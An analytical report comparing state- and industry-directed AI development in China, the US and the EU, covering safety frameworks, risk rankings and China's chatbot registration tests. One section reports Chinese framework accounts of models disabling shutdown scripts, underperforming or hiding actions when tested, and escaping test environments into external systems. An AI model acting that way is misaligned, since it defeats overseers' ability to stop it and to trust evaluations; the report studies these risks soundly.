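# State-directed and industry-directed AI development: effects on safety practices, governance priorities and attention to catastrophic risk

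## What state direction and industry direction mean in China, the United States and the European Union

Under state direction of artificial intelligence (AI) development, the government sets the goals, steers the funding and can order or stop work, whoever owns the companies that do it. Under industry direction, private companies choose the goals, pay for the work and decide when to release a product, within general law. Writers on technology policy usually treat China as the leading example of state direction and the United States as the leading example of industry direction. The European Union (EU) has detailed AI rules but few leading AI companies.

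The distinction matters for safety because whoever directs AI development has a large say in how much testing happens, which dangers the tests cover and whether a bad result delays a launch.

### Terms

Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, for example from weapons built with AI's help, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Officials in Beijing, Brussels and Washington use the word "safety" both for these risks and for lesser harms such as fraud, discriminatory hiring software and false news, and a government can be strict about false news while paying little attention to weapons.

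Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can help cause serious harm. For example, testers might ask a model to fill gaps in instructions for making a pathogen, or to break into a practice computer network. A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model shows them, such as tightening security or delaying release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a comparison by the Oxford AI Governance Institute, which found that these frameworks increasingly share an outline but often differ in terminology and in how specific they are.

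An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can then run or alter the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it, so any decision to withhold it has to come before release. A company that serves a closed model over the internet can still withdraw it after discovering a problem.

### Four questions about who directs the work

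Ownership is a poor guide to whether the state or industry directs AI development, since most of China's leading AI developers are private companies, as their American competitors are. The systems differ more clearly in who funds development, who sets the research agenda, who writes the safety rules, and who can stop a release. In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and generative AI, writes the safety rules and can stop a release.

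| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Private companies, alongside state funds, state-owned enterprises and public computing hubs | Private companies, with the federal government as a large customer | Private companies, many of them American, with EU support programmes |
| Who sets the research agenda? | State plans set economic priorities; companies choose technical goals within them | Companies, with federal plans setting national aims | Companies, the largest of them based abroad |
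| Who writes the safety rules? | The CAC and other ministries, with input from companies and academics | Companies and a few states; no binding federal AI statute as of early 2026 | EU legislators, with companies and experts helping to draft the detail |
| Who can stop a release? | The CAC, before a public launch | The developer; Washington has leverage through contracts and security powers | The developer before launch; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

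Private money dominates AI investment in the United States and is also important in China. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 and the four largest American cloud and platform companies planned to spend $650 billion the following year. In China, the state also invests. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues of rules up to May 2026, describes state-owned enterprises that invest in computing hubs at sites the government coordinates, and a National AI Industry Investment Fund that helps finance model developers. In the same survey, the American government appears mostly as a buyer, with major federal agencies committing roughly $7 billion to cloud computing contracts in fiscal year 2022.

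In China, the state sets the economic priorities for AI but has left companies room for technical ambitions of their own. Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. Their plans give more weight to spreading AI through industry and public services. However, Brookings notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI. In the United States, the leading companies chose AGI as a goal themselves, and federal policy relies on them to drive progress. The EU has little influence over the research agenda of companies whose laboratories are elsewhere.

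Companies help shape AI rules in all three jurisdictions. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes Chinese rule-making as an iterative process involving mid-level officials, academics, corporations, start-ups and think tanks. Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Companies have the largest role in the United States, where the federal government's main risk-management framework is voluntary. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, reports no binding federal AI legislation as of early 2026. Companies' own safety frameworks cover much of what federal law leaves unregulated, though California and New York now require the largest developers to publish theirs.

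The sharpest formal difference is in the power to stop a release. *AI Governance in China* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds that China assesses security before deployment and ties the assessment to national security, while the United States and the EU emphasize managing risk afterwards. The CAC can veto public generative AI services through pre-release registration. The EU's AI Act provides no such veto before release, but it lets the European Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

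American developers set their own direction, but the federal government has growing influence over them. A handful of firms control access to the leading models, so the government can affect most of the market at once through procurement rules, contract disputes and national-security designations. Jernite and colleagues cite federal pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 as evidence. Congress went further against a foreign owner in April 2024, when it ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok within 270 days or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law.

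The power to stop releases can help reduce catastrophic risk only if officials use it for that purpose. *Bounding the Black Box* describes China's risk classes as based mainly on a system's capacity to shape political discourse. A regulator using these classes could block a chatbot for discussing a banned subject but approve one that gives competent advice on nerve agents.

### Bradford's three models and their critics

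The best-known classification is in *Digital Empires*, where the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024) calls the American approach to the digital economy market-driven, the Chinese approach state-driven and the European approach rights-driven. In her account, American policy is based on faith in markets, free speech and innovation, with the government expected to step in mainly for national security. The Chinese government seeks technological dominance, social harmony and control over communications, and uses private companies to act on its behalf. The EU regulates to protect fundamental rights, democratic structures and a fair distribution of benefits. Bradford acknowledges that each model contains elements of the others, and uses the labels to describe what each government prioritizes when its goals conflict.

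The law professor Aziz Huq (2025) points out in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* that this concession makes the typology hard to refute, because any counterexample can count as an exception to a central tendency. Huq looks at what governments did rather than at their rhetoric. The US government has not left the market alone. Silicon Valley grew out of its military spending, its tax credits and procurement helped Apple, and it now subsidises chip factories. Huq concludes that Bradford overstates the contrast between the United States and Europe, and that interests explain policy better than ideologies do. He does accept that the state-driven model is distinctive.

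Xiaotong Sun reports in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* that Wenlong Li objected in 2026 to labels such as "market-driven" as too neat. Li argues that they miss conflicts among domestic interests, the gap between written rules and their enforcement, and the way regulation and industry shape each other over time. American policy supports this argument. The White House is trying to override state AI laws while California keeps passing them. Li calls California's influence on other legislatures the "New California Effect". Classifying the United States as a single market-driven case hides this conflict. Similarly, we can learn little from a strict Chinese rule without knowing how often local officials enforce it and against whom.

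*AI Governance and Geopolitics*, a May 2026 paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), replaces the three labels with two scales. One measures state control, which requires a government both willing and able to direct AI, and the other measures how concentrated private power is. China combines strong state control with what CERRE calls dispersed private power. The term is a little misleading, because China has very large technology companies, but CERRE means that they have little power independent of the state. The EU's AI Act combines strong control with concentrated private power, while European competition law pushes towards dispersing that power.

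CERRE finds that US federal policy has moved towards the Chinese position. Its evidence is the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which describes AI as a race the country must win and extends federal ambitions to energy, data centres, chips, software and standards. The plan contains little about the role of private companies. CERRE considers whether those companies had captured federal policy, but reasons that the plan would then have given them a more prominent place. It prefers to read the plan as a sign that the federal government means to direct them, and cites the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in support.

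What a plan leaves out is weak evidence, since a captured government might have good reason not to mention its patrons. Amazon and Microsoft also supported CERRE's project, although CERRE states that its research is independent. Sun, writing in the same year, still classes federal policy as market-driven, because Washington opposes a new AI regulator and wants to stop states from regulating model development. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Sun considers who writes the safety rules, which is still mainly industry, while CERRE considers who sets the goals and who can pressure whom, where the government has gained influence.

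According to CERRE, the US federal government sought more control over AI while making safety a lower priority. CERRE says the United States has come to resemble China in the tools it uses to direct AI, but not in the substance of its policy. More state direction therefore need not bring more attention to catastrophic risk, and each needs its own evidence.

### Why either model might be safer

The main reasons to expect state direction to be safer are sound but limited. A government can order every developer in its territory to stop at the same time, so no company loses ground to a domestic rival by complying. It does not need to earn a return on a model and can absorb the cost of a delay that would ruin a start-up. It can also compel disclosure and has access to classified knowledge about weapons.

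Arguments that state direction improves safety assume that the government wants to use its authority for that purpose. A state may care more about growth, national power and political stability, and CERRE finds that Chinese AI policy puts leadership and diffusion ahead of risk regulation. Competition also continues under state direction, though it can shift from companies to countries, and no government can order a foreign rival to pause.

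State direction also weakens regulatory oversight. Regulation requires some distance between regulators and companies, as CERRE observes, and that distance shrinks when the state uses companies to carry out its policy, because the state is then judging its own projects. An official who reports that a flagship model is dangerous is also telling superiors that they set the wrong target. Officials may also lack the knowledge to judge a model, because governments played a fairly small part in developing the current generation of AI. CERRE describes this as a threat to technical progress, but it also makes it harder for inspectors to find a model's dangers.

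The best argument for industry direction is expertise. The people who built a model know its weak points and can test it months before any outsider sees it. American policy relies on lawsuits to deal with harm after it occurs, and a developer that fears a ruinous judgment or the loss of many customers also has reason to test carefully. If an independent government oversees the developer, two parties are checking for problems instead of one.

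Liability is weakest as a deterrent where the potential harm is greatest. A court cannot collect more than a company owns, and damage on the scale of a pandemic would exceed any developer's assets, so developers have no financial reason to account for the full expected loss. Competition also weakens the incentive to take precautions. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* discusses work on internal audits by Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply with their own commitments superficially. CERRE warns that in concentrated industries, a few powerful firms pursuing the same goal can form a narrow "thought collective", in which they compete fiercely in the short run but think alike about the long run. Such firms might well overlook the same danger.

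These expectations imply different things about what governments and companies have done. If state authority protects people, a government that can block models should at some point have blocked or delayed one over weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, not only over political content. If expertise and liability protect people, companies should sometimes hold models back when no law requires it, even when a competitor is close behind.

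### Whether industry structure produces the model

A country's model of state or industry direction may affect safety practices, but the model could plausibly itself result from the kind of industry the country has. Bentley Allan and Jonas Nahm make the underlying argument about green technology in *Strategies of Green Industrial Policy* (2024). They reject the idea that each country has a fixed national style and trace the choice of policy to conditions in the particular sector.

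In their theory, whether policy is targeted or open-ended depends on technological uncertainty, because a government can set precise benchmarks only when it knows what success looks like, usually by copying a leader. Who takes the initiative depends on the industry's position in global supply chains. The government coordinates and invests when it has to build a whole supply chain from scratch, but leaves investment and technology to mature firms when they need to compete in an established global market.

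Chinese electric-car policy, for example, became less prescriptive as Chinese companies neared the technological frontier, although the political system did not change. From 2009 Beijing subsidised vehicles that met detailed technical requirements, which later included using batteries from manufacturers on an official list. Chinese companies were still catching up, so officials could copy foreign benchmarks. Once the companies neared the frontier, there was little left to copy. A credit scheme introduced in 2017 required carmakers to earn credits for electric vehicles but let them choose their own technologies and models. Allan and Nahm find similar variation elsewhere, including government-led offshore wind policy in the supposedly free-market United Kingdom.

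Jernite and colleagues apply the argument to AI, but redefine its second condition as market concentration among a few global leaders. They argue that high uncertainty and high concentration go with industry-led strategy and open-ended support. By their figures, the ten largest American listed companies, all technology firms with major stakes in AI, made up 34% of US stock-market value in June 2026. Adding five more firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, raises the share to about 38%, against roughly 23% for a comparable Chinese group. Model development is also spread more widely in China, at least among open-weight developers. Since the start of 2025, 15 organisations based in China have published original models of at least 250 billion parameters on the Hugging Face platform, compared with four in the United States.

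If this is right, the US government lets industry lead partly because a few American companies already lead the world and officials could not set benchmarks for them. The Chinese government plans partly because it has had competitors to catch up with and a domestic chip supply chain to build. The theory also predicts that Chinese policy should become more open-ended as Chinese developers approach the frontier. However, applying the theory to AI still relies on an analogy with batteries. Allan and Nahm study how governments promote industries, but a government might leave research to companies while closely regulating its dangers, as governments do with medicines.

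### The difficulty of telling causes apart

Allan and Nahm's argument complicates comparisons of safety. Suppose that leading the field makes a country's policy industry-led and also makes its companies test for dangerous capabilities, since their models acquire those capabilities first. Industry direction and careful testing would then appear together even if neither influenced the other.

Chinese and American developers differ in computing power as well as capability, and both differences coincide with the difference between state and industry direction. A developer short of chips has less computing power to spare for long evaluations, and the United States has a large lead in spending. Some of China's chip shortage comes from US export controls, so US policy can affect safety practice under Chinese state direction. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan cites both industry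 constraints and Beijing's policy focus as reasons Chinese developers pursue other kinds of progress.

Disclosure customs distort measurements of safety practices because outsiders mostly count what companies publish. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks the same as one that never tests.

It is harder to decide whether to adjust for open weights. A developer that releases its model's weights cannot monitor users or withdraw access, so its safety practices will differ from those of a closed developer under any government. But China's State Council has stated a preference for an open-source AI ecosystem. If companies release weights because the state encourages it, this is one way state direction affects safety, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect under study. If they release weights because they are behind and need users, openness is a separate cause.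 CERRE suggests that Beijing may favour openness because China has no global AI champions, which resembles the second explanation.

Comparing China, the United States and the European Union cannot by itself show how state direction affects safety practices, because there are more plausible explanations than cases. The EU helps less than a third case normally would because it has so few frontier developers of its own. It shows how detailed rules affect companies that mostly answer to another government. Changes within a country are more informative. When the US government tightens control over companies whose engineers, chips and disclosure practices stay much the same, any change in their testing or release decisions is easier to attribute to the government. Differences between companies under the same government also help. If two Chinese developers face the same regulator and one publishes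 far more about dangerous capabilities than the other, state direction cannot fully explain the difference.

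## China's national AI plans and safety governance frameworks

The Chinese government's account of AI risk has changed greatly since 2017, though the country's political system has changed little. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, treated safety mainly as a condition for building a large AI industry. By September 2026 a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was warning about models that improve themselves, resist shutdown and hide their abilities. Most of this change is in non-binding documents, so its effect on safety depends on how Chinese policy documents become duties for companies.

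### How a priority reaches a company

Communist Party leaders set priorities and announce them in decisions of the Central Committee, a body of about 200 full members, and at study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials. The State Council then writes plans, often with numerical targets, and ministries and regulators such as the CAC issue rules to carry them out. Standards committees supply the technical detail. The most important one for AI safety is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies come last in this process, when they follow the standards and file forms, though they may have helped with the drafting. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of TC260's 2025 safety framework.

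Labelling of AI-generated content moved quickly from high-level policy to standards in force. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". An expert told China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, that no document at that level had previously referred to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than acceptable content. In September 2024 TC260 published its first AI safety framework. In January 2025 it published a draft list of the standards needed to implement the framework, and by that autumn the labelling standards were in force. The CAC had already required labels on some synthetic media since 2023, which gave labelling a head start.

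Chinese policy on catastrophic risk has developed more slowly. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping asked for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The State Council repeated the request that August in AI Plus, its programme for spreading AI through the economy. In September 2026, TC260 used almost the same words in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), but placed them under a principle about preventing loss of control. This made Xi's general request more specific, but did not turn it into a test that developers must pass.

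China's first national standards on AI security, finished in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the report as mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also includes limits on how much an agent may do alone and ways for people to intervene.

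The guidelines on agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 come closest to an instruction for companies. Under these guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The phrase covers both an agent that escapes its operators and the more common problem of an office agent that deletes the wrong files.

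### What the national plans ask for

Four documents and meetings set the direction for Chinese AI policy between 2017 and 2030.

| | On development | On safety |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan (State Council, July 2017) | Keep pace with leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan | Initial laws and ethical norms by 2025, and the ability to assess and control AI safety |
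| Politburo study session (April 2025) | Self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software; wide practical use | Faster law-making; monitoring, warning and emergency response |
| AI Plus (State Council, August 2025) | Over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and over 90% by 2030 | Precautions against opaque models, hallucinations and discrimination; monitoring, warning and emergency response |
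| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–2030 (Central Committee recommendations, October 2025) | AI Plus in full, with a leading position in industrial uses | Better laws, policies, usage rules and ethical guidelines; stronger national security capacity in AI |

China's national AI plans all mention safety, including those written before 2025. The 2017 plan even included a line about international research on "robot alienation", which roughly means machines turning against their purpose. But the development goals have numbers and dates, while the safety goals mostly call for building capacities. A provincial official can report that 70% of local firms use AI agents, but there is no comparable figure for how many models to test for dangerous capabilities or what result should delay a launch. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) adds that local officials have their own incentives to build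 computing infrastructure and show high adoption.

China's goals also shifted from technological leadership in 2017 towards adoption in 2025, which affects which dangers seem pressing. A government that wants agents in most workplaces by 2030 has a more immediate reason to worry about malfunctioning agents than to study a more capable model that no company in China has built yet.

### Three versions of the safety framework

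TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version lists types of risk, matches them with technical remedies and recommends measures for regulators and companies.

Framework 1.0 already contained a loss-of-control scenario, though it was about a distant future. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted the framework's "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

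In Framework 2.0, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in machine intelligence and a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also warned of losing control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", which extremists might obtain through AI systems. Sheehan and Singer, who quote this warning, consider it perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with military uses during training. TC260 proposed removing sensitive material from training data, keeping final decisions with humans, and installing circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

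TC260 was less convincing on open-weight models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers. Framework 2.0 warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but the only technical remedy it offered was better assessment of how flaws spread between models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. Removing data before training is a more effective safeguard for an open-weight model than a circuit breaker, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the circuit breaker out.

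Framework 3.0 treats several of these dangers, previously described as future risks, as current ones. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under CAC guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and released it on 14 September 2026. The preface says AI already shows signs of "recursive" self-improvement, in which a system helps make itself more capable and the improved system then does the same. It also raises the question of whether the technology's speed and direction could go beyond what humans can foresee or control.

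A separate box describes three kinds of behaviour that developers and researchers have reported. Some models, when told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions to get a better safety result. Models have also broken out of test environments and into real external systems to raise their scores. This third behaviour closely matches a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

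TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens both the validity of safety evaluations and people's ability to interrupt a system. The problem is particularly serious for Chinese policy, which relies heavily on tests and technical standards. If a model can recognise a test and hide an ability, a good result may show only that the model behaved well during the test. Inspectors would need to examine the model's internals or monitor it after launch to learn more.

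The framework sets out its overall priorities in one long sentence near the start. It calls promoting AI innovation the "first task", describes preventing risk as the starting point and ultimate aim of governance, and proposes to "actively study" consensus rules on catastrophic risk. The reference to innovation is a stock phrase that was already in the 2024 version, and Party documents have called development the first task for decades. It is therefore little evidence of what the drafters think of recursive self-improvement, though it does show what a standards committee cannot contradict. The commitment on catastrophic risk is also weak as written, because it covers only studying rules, not adopting them, and the sentence includes no threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

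TC260's list of AI safety risks includes foreign export controls that could cut off chips and software, alongside data poisoning and models that deceive their testers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it is easier to put such different risks on one list, and readers have more trouble telling which ones take priority.

### What legal force the frameworks have

The frameworks are not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark" which regulators may follow. Sheehan and Singer compare the 2025 version with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect China to convert its guidance into binding standards much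 faster.

The conversion began ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, when TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its use. Sector regulators could then adapt the grades to medicine, finance or transport. Chinese standards can be mandatory or recommended, but a recommended standard gains force when a regulator uses it to judge compliance.

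Developers have another reason to read the frameworks closely: the CAC, which supervises TC260, also decides whether a public generative AI service may launch. The regulator could ask developers about a danger within a year of its appearing in the framework in September. The frameworks therefore have more influence than an equivalent American document would, even if no company can yet point to a model that failed review because of the loss-of-control section.

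Sheehan and Singer also concluded that the 2025 framework was mainly for a domestic audience, which makes it better evidence of official thinking. TC260 did publish an official English translation and present the project as part of China's global AI diplomacy. But it released the text at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China promoted a different AI initiative, and the first version had already led to domestic standards.

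### Where officials rank loss of control

The clearest ranking of AI risks comes from a 58-page report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published in November 2025. CAICT helps write standards and runs safety evaluations, and serves as a think tank for China's industry ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gave high priority to severe harms that current systems already cause and medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. Loss of control over AGI received medium to low priority because CAICT judged it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology.

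CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation, but its method gives a danger lower priority when the technology behind it is immature. This is a weakness in handling catastrophic risks, because precautions are easiest to take, and regulators have the most time to prepare them, before a technology matures. The report also did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance.

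CAICT's testing fits the ranking, with substantial effort on cyberattacks and narrower reporting on loss of control than before. Alongside the report, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and CAICT rated two of the models high-risk. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in the newsletter ChinAI that CAICT's safety benchmark of April 2024 included models' desire for power and hostility to humanity. Its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only hallucinations.

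By September 2026 the CAC was using much stronger language. Wang Lihong, deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five groups of AI risks at a press conference, which Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported in full. Wang listed leaps in model capability second, after basic technical unreliability. Wang cited recent cases in which agents had bypassed their restrictions and attacked real systems, and called for "high vigilance" about extreme loss of control.

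Wang said that AI lowers the barrier to entry in biology and genetics and could lead to breaches of research ethics, but did not mention weapons. Two weeks later, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about AI and biological weapons. According to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China gives equal weight to development and security and pointed to Framework 3.0, but did not assess the weapons risk. A November 2025 arms control white paper had been more specific, calling the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent".

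The contrast between CAICT and the CAC does not necessarily show a change of policy, because the two bodies have different jobs and made their statements ten months apart, with new incidents in between. CAICT might rank loss of control higher today. The CAC might have sounded more worried than CAICT even in 2025, since its job is to control information and networks, while MIIT's is to promote industrial growth.

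The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, put political stability first. In a September 2026 essay, the minister, Chen Yixin, listed six categories of AI risk, starting with hostile forces using synthetic video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. Chen called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. Chen also warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. These concerns are serious, but they involve enemies using AI rather than people losing control of it.

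### Chinese leaders on human control

Senior leaders raised the risk of losing control of AI later than TC260 did. Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. Li went further at a forum in Dalian in June 2026, warning that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's summary of the speech, *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

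In July 2026, Xi addressed the Shanghai conference in person for the first time and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in Stanford's DigiChina *Forum* that Xi made his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI in the speech. He had used the term that January about future technologies in general.

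Arcesati doubts that Xi meant by "control" what Western safety researchers mean. Those researchers worry chiefly about alignment, or making a model's goals match what its developers intend. In Chinese policy, "control" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech suggested a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgment and power. Xi's distinction between risks inherent in AI and secondary risks, however, may show concern about flaws in the models themselves.

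In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the timing to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged behind American ones, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. As Chinese models approached the frontier, their dangers and China's credibility with foreign governments and customers became more relevant.

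### Serious concern or confidence in control

One reading of this record is that the Chinese state takes catastrophic risk seriously and is preparing for it. In about two years, loss of control has moved from a speculative passage in a technical document to speeches by the head of the Party, and each description has been more concrete than the last. The Party also has a selfish reason to care. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. Thorbecke (2026) similarly argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that even officials who publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering have little to gain from autonomous machines that threaten the Party's hold on power.

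Other analysts think the Chinese government considers AI manageable and growth urgent. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely viewing AI as "a powerful but governable technology". Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans weigh speed against safety and debate how much evidence of safety to require before deployment. Chinese officials, in Lee's account, weigh speed against control and debate whether the spread of AI weakens the Party's command of information, data and social order.

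According to Lee, the CAC and the Ministry of State Security favour control over AI, while MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planner, favour rapid development. Lee concedes that this division is imperfect, since MIIT helped issue the labelling rules and the CAC supervises the body that wrote the safety frameworks. Lee finds that China's specialists in frontier risk, notably those at state-backed laboratories and universities, have far less authority than either camp. The most immediate danger for a company is a violation involving politically sensitive content, which could jeopardise its business long before any model caused a catastrophe.

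Lee's argument about who holds power is persuasive, but control and safety can overlap more than the contrast implies. A regulator that insists on being able to trace an AI agent's actions and stop the agent is better able to guard against loss of control, whatever the regulator's motive. The overlap is much smaller for weapons, because monitoring political speech does not help determine whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

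The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders consider loss of control a real possibility and expect to handle it with standards, testing and emergency plans while development continues. When American executives called for slower AI development in September 2026, Beijing rejected the idea. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer judged that China weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Since then, the rhetoric has shifted toward concern about risk, but practice has changed less.

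State direction plausibly explains why, once China's leaders settle on a concern, the same phrases appear in plans, frameworks and draft standards within months. It does not explain why concern about these dangers grew when it did, because China had the same political system in 2017, when the State Council gave them one line, as in 2026, when Xi devoted part of a major speech to them. Between those years, models became more capable, incidents occurred abroad, and diplomacy with Washington changed. Lu's account relies on the first of these changes.

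### The planned AI law

A national AI law would show more about China's priorities than another framework, because it could create duties and penalties. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer and gave it less urgency. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft. In 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an Article 20 that commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision, but sets no detailed obligations for developers.

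Work on a broader law picked up in 2026. Xi called for new AI laws in the July speech, and in August a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into legislation. That autumn, officials announced plans for laws covering AI's full life cycle. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the laws are intended to cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, and that the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng promised regular updates. There is no official text or timetable yet.

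The proposal most relevant to catastrophic risk is from Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of an unofficial model law. Zhou wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, but acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

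Such a power would fill a gap left by the CAC's veto, which covers only public launches. A model that can improve itself or break out of a test environment may be dangerous before launch, while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

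## China's registration of generative AI before launch

The CAC's power to stop a public launch comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to test it, file the results and wait for approval. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) called China the first and only country to require a licence to launch such services. The tests are detailed, but they cover illegal, offensive and unreliable answers far more thoroughly than weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

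### One chatbot's route to approval

A start-up in Hangzhou that has trained its own model and wants to launch a general chatbot must follow the Interim Measures because the public in mainland China will use the chatbot. The duty to register covers only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, but a chatbot that will discuss almost anything with anyone clearly qualifies.

The detailed requirements first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). Its successor is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The new standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the main numerical requirements. It is formally a recommended standard, but it was written to support registration.

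The start-up begins with its training data. It samples each source before collecting from it, and must exclude the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After it filters the data, staff check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be clean. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

Next the start-up tests the model. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 of them at random and checks the model's answers by hand and with software. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. To test refusals, the company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more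 than 5% of the second.

TC260-003 lets the company conduct the safety assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If the company conducts its own, three people sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the overall assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. An application that misses a requirement is not automatically rejected, since the company can show that another measure works equally well or explain how it will comply later.

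The start-up then files with the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the application before the national CAC decides. Officials can ask the model their own questions. If the start-up had built its chatbot on another company's model, TC260-003 would have required that model to be on file already.

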